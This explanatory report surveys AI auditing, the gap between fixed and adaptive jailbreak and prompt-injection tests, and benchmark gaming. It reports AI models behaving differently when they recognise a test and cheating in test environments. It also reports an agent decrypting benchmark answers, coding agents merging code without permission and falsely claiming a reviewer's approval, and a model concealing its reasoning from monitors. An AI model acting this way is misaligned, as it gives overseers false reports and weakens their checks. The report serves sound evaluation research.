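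At level 1, an auditor spends a few weeks testing one system through an ordinary interface and can switch off its safety filters. The auditor also reads some internal documents and takes most of the company's statements on trust. This can reveal dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out and obvious gaps in the documentation, but not an undisclosed model or deliberate concealment. The auditor could honestly conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

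A Level 2 audit takes months. The auditor interviews staff, sees records of decisions and incidents, and repeats a sample of the company's own evaluations, which should reveal whether the company reported only the favourable ones. The auditor also checks that the audited model is the one customers get. That check would have caught Qihoo 360, which had its antivirus product tested with a detection engine that most users didn't have. But the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone.

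At level 3, auditors mostly don't assume that the company is acting in good faith. Several auditors work with the company for years and can examine anything, and someone other than the company has to pay them. They compare its use of computing hardware with the training runs it has disclosed, so a large secret model should show up as computing power that those runs don't account for. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical reader still wouldn't rely on level 3 when the stakes are highest, because somebody might have tampered with the monitoring.

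Level 4 is for that reader. Separate teams make unannounced inspections, check the hardware for tampering and keep logs that nobody can alter without leaving traces. The standard of proof comes from arms control, and Level 4 could be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China. The remaining risk is evasion by methods that the system's designers never thought of.

When the proposal appeared in January 2026, only level 1 was in use. Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to become feasible within months, given some investment, but considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible at that time. Companies could therefore buy only audits that rely on the client's honesty. Daihatsu's staff altered test cars and submitted false data for decades, and a level 1 audit, in which the auditor accepts a company's written statements, would probably have missed most of it. Brundage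 and colleagues would reply that such an audit is still better than a company's assessment of itself. They recommend level 1 only as a minimum, with level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Some of their other recommendations address weaknesses that earlier schemes have exposed. They want findings to lapse automatically once their assumptions stop being true, whereas an iBeta letter stays on the website. They also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, and to run tests in secure environments where the company can't watch. Such environments would solve the problem AV-TEST had when Tencent's software reported back on the programs it was running. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one, though only on small systems that no customer was using.

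Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 several million dollars a year. A leading developer could afford any of these. Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems, including AIUC, so they have an interest in a large market for audits, though it counts in their favour that they are candid about what the cheaper audits would miss.

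A company that has bought a level 1 audit may be less candid. Liveness vendors already describe "Level 2" as protection against masks that the test never included, and an AI company could easily advertise itself as "independently audited" without stating the level. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its level, scope and reasoning in a standard form. Customers could then check the claim if the company published at least a summary of the report.

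## Fixed attack sets and adaptive attackers in tests of AI safeguards

AI developers use safeguards meant to keep a model from giving dangerous help, even to someone who tries hard to get it. They train the model to refuse harmful requests and add filters that check what users send and what the model answers. A technique that gets past these safeguards is called a jailbreak. Agents that read emails or web pages also face prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in that material to make the agent act against its user.

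The simplest way to test a safeguard is to collect harmful prompts, send them all to the model and count how many get a harmful answer. HarmBench is a popular collection of such prompts. AgentDojo tests for prompt injection by putting a fixed attack text into the emails and files an agent has to read. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that work. Developers often report the share of requests refused instead. For example, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

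Researchers can attack an AI safeguard thousands of times for little money because they don't need to build masks or recruit volunteers, as they do in liveness testing. The evidence on how a fixed test compares with an adaptive attacker is therefore much better for AI safeguards than for liveness testing.

### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The defences included added prompt instructions, training on known attacks, filters, and checks that the attacker was not supposed to know about. For most of the defences, the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. MetaSecAlign is a model trained to ignore injected instructions. Its designers had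 reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time.

For AgentDojo, the researchers wrote a program that generated an attack, recorded the defended system's response, and used it to generate the next attack. The program could make up to 800 attempts in each of 80 scenarios. The table gives the attack success rates for two of the models they used.

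| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
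| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini the fixed attack never worked, even with no defence at all. The maker of any of the seven defences could have truthfully reported a perfect score on that model, although the defence had contributed nothing to it. By the rule of three, 80 clean scenarios put the success rate of that particular attack below about 4%. The adaptive program succeeded in roughly half to four-fifths of the same kind of scenario. (The 81% for Protect AI doesn't mean that the filter made matters worse, because the researchers left some tasks out of that row.)

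The program usually needed far fewer than 800 attempts. When it beat a defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of attempts was between 14 and 46, depending on the defence.

These attackers had some advantages. When the program attacked a filter, it could see the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker often can't, and the researchers set no tight limit on computing power. They also left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because the attacks could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. So the study doesn't show that every possible defence fails. But such defences suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do.

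Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers. One filter, PIGuard, also gave some protection against the adaptive program, but with it switched on, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

### A competition for human attackers

The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. The participants weren't told which challenges had a defence, and they beat all 40.

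In the 29 scenarios that people and the program both attempted, the program succeeded in 69% and the participants in 100%. This comparison favors the people, because it counts a scenario as beaten if any of them succeeded, while the program had a single run. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them beat 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. One skilled person therefore did about as well as the program, and the crowd did much better than either. This is a problem for a testing laboratory, which has a few staff and a few weeks, while a popular product will face a crowd for as long as it is on sale.

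Most of the crowd's attempts failed. Only 0.4% of submissions worked against one setting of GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting. A certificate that reported the success rate per attempt would have made that system look very secure.

### MLCommons' Resilience Gap

AILuminate's grades, described earlier, come from prompts with no serious attempt to get round the safeguards. MLCommons' separate jailbreak benchmark measures what happens when someone does attempt it. The tester first sends the chatbot 1,200 public prompts in twelve risk categories, as an ordinary user might, according to MLCommons. The tester then repeats the measurement with jailbreaks applied, using the same automated judges. MLCommons defines the Resilience Gap as

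$$\text{gap} = \text{acceptable answers without attack} - \text{acceptable answers under attack}$$

with both terms expressed as shares of all answers. MLCommons tested 39 models, and none scored as well under attack as it had without one.

The gap helps a developer look for weaknesses, but a buyer could easily misread it. A chatbot that falls from 99% acceptable answers to 84% under attack has a gap of 15 points. One that falls from 80% to 70% has a gap of only 10 points, yet it is less safe in both conditions. A buyer who worries about attackers should look at the score under attack first.

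The benchmark also uses only public, widely known jailbreaks, so its set of attacks is fixed too, and developers can prepare for it. The result is probably a fair guide to how well a chatbot would resist someone who copies a jailbreak from the internet, as most attackers presumably do, but it likely overstates the chatbot's resistance to someone who invents a new one.

### Newer results, including a defence that held

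Studies from 2026 mostly find the same pattern, though the gaps vary a lot. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a small Llama model, the adaptive rate was 11.5 points higher. But the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a "vulnerable subset" of 40, so some of the difference may come from the choice of cases.

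*AutoDojo* (2026) found the same problem with newer models that the GPT-5 Mini results had revealed. The fixed attack worked only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to that model would seem to work. Adaptive attacks got through most of the defences that had stopped the fixed one. Against some weak defences, though, the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one, so a low success rate in an adaptive test may just mean that the attacker was poor. A careful laboratory would run both kinds of attack and count the result of whichever succeeded more often.

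*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of one defence that held up, Progent, which works outside the model and restricts what the agent may do. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed with Progent in mind did no better. This makes sense because even an attacker who tricks the model can't make it take an action the policy forbids. The researchers tried only one hand-made adaptive attack, which is much weaker evidence than 800 automated attempts would be, but Progent's own designers had found similarly low rates with other adaptive attacks.

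In a simulated Slack workspace, the defence reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 47.5% to 20.8%, and the defended agent made about 15 times as many calls to the model. A company that bought an agent to save staff time might well switch off such a defence.

### Why attackers do better than the fixed set

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) helps to separate two explanations. An adaptive attacker can try again, and can also learn from the model's replies. The researchers took 100 harmful requests and compared a fixed attack, an attacker with several attempts who never saw the replies, and one who did see them:

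| | No defence | Layered defence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack | 33 | 11 |
| Several attempts, replies hidden | 70 | 41 |
| Several attempts, replies visible | 72 | 48 |

Without a defence, the chance to try again accounted for 37 of the 39 extra successes. With the defence, it accounted for 30 of 37 extra successes, so learning from the replies mattered somewhat more. The success rate of the attacker's first attempt was within 7 percentage points of the fixed set's in every configuration. In this experiment, then, the fixed set predicted the success of a single attempt fairly well but badly underestimated an attacker who kept trying.

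A provider that runs the model itself can limit attempts or close suspicious accounts, much as a bank can. These controls are unavailable for an open-weight model because attackers can download it and query it in private as often as they like.

The other explanation concerns which attacks are in the set. Let s(x) be the chance that an attack x succeeds. A fixed set drawn from some collection D of known attacks estimates an average, while an attacker looks for a maximum:

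$$\text{fixed set: } \operatorname{E}_{x \sim D}[s(x)] \qquad\qquad \text{attacker: } \max_{x} s(x)$$

The maximum covers every attack anyone could devise, so testing more prompts from D provides almost no information about it, as with untried species of fake. Defence designers often make this problem worse by using known attacks while building the defence, which lowers the average without changing the maximum much. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences with near-zero scores on public tests are often among the easiest to break with a new attack.

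*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) illustrates this with its own detector, which scores each prompt and blocks those past a threshold. The usual measure of such a detector is how reliably it ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones in a fixed collection. But an attacker needs only one wording of a harmful request that stays on the safe side of the threshold. An adaptive attack succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests with one model and 47 of 50 with another, and the detector flagged none of them. The paper therefore claims only that the detector catches new attacks that don't adapt to it.

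Developers' internal screens can fail in the same way. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues found that a model given enough attempts could produce harmful training data that passed a safety screen.

### What a fixed set still does well

A fixed attack set is the right tool for checking whether old weaknesses have returned after a developer changes a model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing on new models. Some of these sets come from adaptive testers. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in OpenAI's monitoring system, and OpenAI then used them as a test set to measure improvements.

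Fixed sets also work well for measuring ordinary behaviour. Someone with a harmless question isn't searching for a wording that the model will refuse, so a buyer wants to know the average refusal rate over typical questions. The study of the layered defence used a set of safe questions to measure false refusals. A simple reminder in the prompt lowered attack success by 11.7 points for every extra point of false refusals, but the layered defence lowered it by only 2.9. Two products with the same attack score could therefore differ greatly in how often they refuse safe questions.

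Comparing the security of two products is harder. In the same study, the fixed set and the adaptive attacker ranked the defences in the same order. But Cisco, which sells AI security products, found less agreement when it attacked 15 models with single messages and then with longer conversations. The success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% against Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by almost 35 percentage points against Amazon's Nova Lite. A buyer who ranked these models by their resistance to single messages could easily choose the wrong one for a product that holds conversations.

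A fixed attack set can also exaggerate a new model's improvement over its predecessor. OpenAI built its fixed jailbreak set by having other AI models write prompts designed to beat its past models, and it acknowledges that those models' lower scores are to be expected. If the 91.5% for Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol come from such prompts, part of the improvement comes from how OpenAI chose them. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in Astra's training. This is a good check on whether Astra had merely learned the test, but it doesn't make the comparison with older models fair.

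The system card also includes a test that accounts better for repeated attempts. Automated attackers converse with the model and adapt to its answers, and for a budget of n attempts the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra also outperformed earlier models on this test, which is stronger evidence of improvement than the fixed-set score. For injected instructions in outside material, OpenAI reports only the model's average success rate per attempt, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. This is an impressive 18-fold reduction in the failure rate, but a bank deciding whether to let an agent read strangers' emails would also need to know how the agent performs against a hundred attempts by the same person.

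### Measuring the effort an attack takes

Since experts nearly always find a jailbreak eventually, the UK AI Security Institute records how long they need. This measure resembles the attack potential that Common Criteria evaluators assign, but it is based mainly on expert time. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that its testers have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have examined. This took 10 minutes of expert time for one system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later. A pass-or-fail test would have failed both systems without showing the improvement.

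The figures for 2026 are similar. According to The Decoder, the institute needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. The earlier seven-hour figure is for biological misuse and the six-hour figure is for cyberattacks, so the two don't show that safeguards have stopped improving.

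The time needed to jailbreak a model depends heavily on the subject of the request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A developer that advertised the five hours without naming the category would mislead its customers. Davies attributes the improvements in safeguards to effort and investment. The institute's data support him, since they show almost no correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack.

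The time an attack takes also depends on who is attacking. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts, and a better team would presumably be faster. If the institute's staff gain skill or better tools, a new model could look weaker than an old one with identical safeguards. Luck also matters. Nasr and colleagues found that their search program's results varied greatly from run to run, and a single expert's search is probably no more predictable. Using several independent teams would give a better estimate but cost several times as much.

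The date matters because jailbreaks spread, and one that takes seven hours to find may take the next person a few minutes to copy. The ten-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, so that figure leaves out the time spent finding it. Fixes, by contrast, can make attacks take longer. OpenAI updated its safeguards after the GPT-5.5 test, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, so nobody could say whether six hours was still about right for the product customers got.

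FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, measures effort in a way that depends less on individual testers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreaking techniques. FAR.AI ran it on four leading models under the same conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find a jailbreak that worked in every area, and $24 was enough to find one for cyberattack requests alone. The toolkit also broke Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. It found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

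These prices are much easier to compare than hours of expert time, and FAR.AI names the models that did badly as well as those that did well. But the toolkit starts from a fixed list of techniques, which may limit what it finds. Before GPT-5.6 launched, the institute's experts found universal cyber jailbreaks in it, some within hours, while FAR.AI's toolkit later found none in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had by then fixed the jailbreaks it knew about, which may explain the difference, but the experts may also have used ideas that were not in the toolkit. FAR.AI warns that its result is "not a certificate of safety" and that a skilled attacker could probably find many more ways in.

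Rohin Shah, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. That's a reasonable objection to treating the price as a measure of harm, but it doesn't explain why Gemini broke for under $300 when two competitors withstood the same attacks.

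## AI models that are built or behave differently for a test

A test of a model's safeguards helps customers only if they get the model that was tested and it behaves the same way for them. Developers can submit a special version for testing, much as Qihoo 360 did with its antivirus program. Even when customers get the tested model, it may behave differently for them without anyone intending it, because current models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use.

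### The version on the leaderboard

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a popular chatbot ranking. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes produce chess-style ratings. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, its launch post, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, advertised a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. The Maverick that people could download was a different version.

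LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. The version Meta had entered wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, which The Decoder took as a sign that Meta had tuned it for the ranking. In a statement quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters, and announced a change to its rules. *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* quotes the reply from Ashley Gabriel, a Meta spokesperson, who said that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was optimised for chat and "also performs well on LMArena".

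LMArena later ranked the released version 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, below several models that were already months old. Anyone who downloaded Maverick because of its second place therefore got the model that came 32nd. Meta's reply still has some merit, since the launch post used the word "experimental" and developers are entitled to try out variants. The ranking measures what voters like rather than safety, but a developer could make the same substitution on a safety test by entering an unusually cautious variant and selling a more obliging one.

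### The best of many tries

Developers could also test several variants in private and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. A 50-point lead means winning about 57% of head-to-head votes instead of half.

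Some of that gain is luck. Suppose a developer enters k equally good variants with a true rating of μ, and voting adds a random error with standard deviation σ to each score. The expected value of the best score is

$$\operatorname{E}[\text{best of } k] = \mu + c_k\,\sigma$$

where c<sub>k</sub> is about 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty, if the errors follow a normal distribution. With σ at 10 points, publishing the best of 20 adds about 19 points to a model that is no better than the other 19.

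Real variants also differ in quality, and there is nothing wrong with choosing a better one. If the true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the errors one of 15, the scores have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{20^2 + 15^2} = 25$$

and the best of 20 leads the average by about 47 points. Luck accounts for 15²/25² of that lead, or 36%, which is 17 points. The developer could remove this part by scoring the winner again on fresh votes. The other 30 points are a real advantage with Arena's voters, but customers benefit from them only if the developer releases the variant that won.

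### Questions that leak into training

A score can also rise because the model's training data contains the test questions. SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, consists of 500 problems from open-source projects. The original fixes are public, and many developers train their models on the same projects. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the test, which it had helped create.

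OpenAI had an AI model question three others, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out what they had memorized about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

The test also had errors that made this knowledge more useful. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its older models had not solved consistently, and found that 59.4% had serious flaws, such as requiring a function name that the problem never mentioned. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the test, so a model without inside knowledge could hardly score much above 84%. The leading score was already 80.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included details from a later version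 of the software, in which the programmers had added a setting that the test required but the problem didn't mention.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which showed fewer and milder leaks. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of that test's tasks were broken too. It now favours privately written problems, which resemble AILuminate's hidden prompts.

Leaks in a safety test are worse than leaks in an ability test because a model that has learned the approved answers looks safer than it is. Leaks in an ability test exaggerate what a model can do, which may at least encourage caution about releasing it.

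A model with web access may be able to find a test's answers online even if it never saw them in training. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information online, and some of its answers have leaked into papers and blog posts, where a model can come across them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which Claude instead worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

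### Can models tell?

Opus 4.6's behaviour is an example of evaluation awareness. The term covers three claims: that a model can distinguish a test from real use, that its output states this, and that it behaves differently as a result. The evidence is strongest for the first claim.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The measure was AUC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline. Both models and people did better on transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks than on chats.

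In a newer OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found a much sharper separation between tests and real use. They had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own behaviour. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each of six groups of tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. In its reasoning, it cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

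That accuracy would be enough for a model to cheat as Volkswagen's cars did. A model that misbehaved only when it judged a conversation to be real would behave well in nearly all of those tests, and could still misbehave in about 95% of real conversations. These figures don't show that GPT-5.2 does this. The researchers asked it directly, in a separate session, whether conversations were real, so they measured an ability that it may not use while working.

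*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the internal activity of six models. In all six, it separated test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7. The models' internal activity therefore differs between test and real prompts, but the difference might come from the format of the prompts and have no effect on behaviour.

### Do they say so?

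Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can search it for remarks about being tested. Williams and colleagues found such remarks in 26.8% of transcripts from tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend). The share was 1.2% in tests for cheating on coding tasks and 0.018% in real use. It was zero in tests of ability, although GPT-5.2 had identified almost all of those as tests when asked. A tester who relied on what the model wrote would have missed nearly all of its ability to recognize tests.

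Models can still say that they recognise a test often enough to make its results unreliable. Anthropic used to report how its models behaved in three invented scenarios, in which a model could commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for a financial crime. It withheld the full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often remarked that the scenarios were tests. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, Anthropic added that it expected the model to have often recognised the tests without saying so across all the scenarios, and that it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations. A company that published only the tests its models passed would have had no reason to disclose these doubts.

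### Do they act differently?

To find out whether a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, researchers have to change that recognition and keep the rest of the test the same. One method is steering, in which they find a pattern of the model's internal activity that accompanies an idea, such as "this scenario is fake", suppress it, and run the same test again.

When Anthropic suppressed the pattern for "fake or suspicious content" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned being tested much less and misbehaved more. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, describes these results in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). He would expect them if recognising a test had been causing some of the model's good behaviour.

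Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a similar experiment. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card, suppressing the model's recognition of tests made it more willing to help people misuse it and to follow harmful instructions from the company deploying it, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. So recognizing tests may have improved the model's results for some kinds of harm and hardly affected others.

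Steering is imprecise, though. A model that no longer notices anything suspicious about a scenario may also fail to notice that a request is suspicious, and so help with misuse for a reason unrelated to tests. This explanation fits the deception results less well, but steering had little effect on deception.

A simpler method is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment done after Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026. In an environment with a tempting way to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of attempts. It cheated in 7% when peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

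This is one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. A comparison in the same post is more worrying. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the environments in peralice's own benchmark, which contain deliberate temptations, but it exploited a weak scoring program in an ordinary coding test. A laboratory that used only the deliberate traps would have judged it too favorably.

Anthropic's figures for the sister model, Claude Mythos 5.2, do not show how large the effect is. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the model scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness in 43% of automated audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A score of 6 means that internal evidence connects the model's recognition that it is being tested to a specific choice. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little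 or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra. It built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond the target it was allowed to attack. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. That would be a large improvement if it carried over to real use, but Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reports that Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated, which raises the concern that it behaved well only for the test. Six days after publishing its system card, OpenAI revised it to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

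### Evidence that tests can look worse than use

Recognizing a test doesn't always improve a model's result. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's tests and in comparable real tasks. All six made the right choice less often in the tests. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test.

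Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective of the test raised the success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, give an example of how a model can mistake the objective. It may correctly identify a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions but conclude that the tester will reward obedience, and so follow the instructions when it should refuse.

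These results don't necessarily conflict with peralice's, because the models were different and the line added for Fable 5.2 mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, which strongly hints at the objective. Together, the two sets of results suggest that a model's guess about what the tester wants matters more than whether it recognises the test. This makes the error hard to correct, because a laboratory can't assume that an AI model's result is too good or too bad without measuring the bias. Volkswagen's software, by contrast, always made the car look cleaner, so a regulator knew the direction of the bias.

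### Tests made from real conversations

Williams and colleagues propose making the test so realistic that the model has little to recognise it by. They take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove the identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counts how often the replies contain each kind of misbehaviour.

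GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.38% for real ones. The method also predicted behaviour fairly well. For kinds of prohibited content whose frequency changed by at least half after a release, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Most of its estimates of misbehaviour rates were within a factor of two to five of the true rates.

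For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between their simulation and the real product, which they may be able to fix.

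Rare disasters are a more basic limit. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, the chance that it appears in a simulation of one million is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.095$$

so nine times out of ten the simulation would miss it. Ordinary conversations also contain few determined attackers, so this method complements adaptive attacks and can't replace them.

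Agents are harder to simulate because they edit files and use other software. Williams and colleagues had a second model make up that software's responses. When this model had access to the original code, past records and read-only network services, its responses fooled an AI judge 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing. Without that access, the rate was 11.6%.

An outside laboratory normally has no access to a developer's private conversation data, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the method identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but would be a weak basis for a certificate. To get the more accurate results, a laboratory would need the developer's cooperation in sharing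 its data.

### Monitoring a model in use

Studying a model in real use avoids the question of whether a test is realistic. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe cases of evading oversight and of overstating success each appeared in around 2% of sessions. Some agents added code to a project's main version without permission, and others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

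Monitoring works well for common faults, since a 2% rate is easy to detect in thousands of sessions. But it finds faults only after they have happened, which is acceptable for an exaggerated progress report but not for a biological weapon. It also depends on the monitor correctly interpreting the model's behavior. Williams and colleagues warn that detecting deception often requires the model's written reasoning to reveal its intent. According to Transformer, OpenAI found that Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models and could manipulate its written reasoning to hide incriminating information.

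### Matching versions and testing again

The special version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second but the released model ranked 32nd, which shows how much checking the version can matter. The check was easy because anyone could download the released model. A laboratory can also compare an open-weight model's files, bit by bit, with those it tested. If a model runs only on the developer's computers, the laboratory can buy an ordinary account and compare the answers with those from the test, but it can't see which model is answering, and the developer might recognise the account.

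Even an honest developer may not offer a single version to test. Claude Fable 5 passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when its safeguards were triggered. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in the index compiled by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers in the score. Another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one including those answers and one counting every refusal as a failure. Both scoring methods are defensible, but a buyer could not tell from a certificate that named only "Claude Fable 5" which combination of models and filters the laboratory had tested.

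Retesting each new version may not be enough. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than it changed between that model and the next. Some of this variation probably came from changes in what users asked for, and some from OpenAI's adjustments to the model's standing instructions. Neither would necessarily change the name or version number on a certificate, so a laboratory that waited for a new model before testing again could miss much of the variation.
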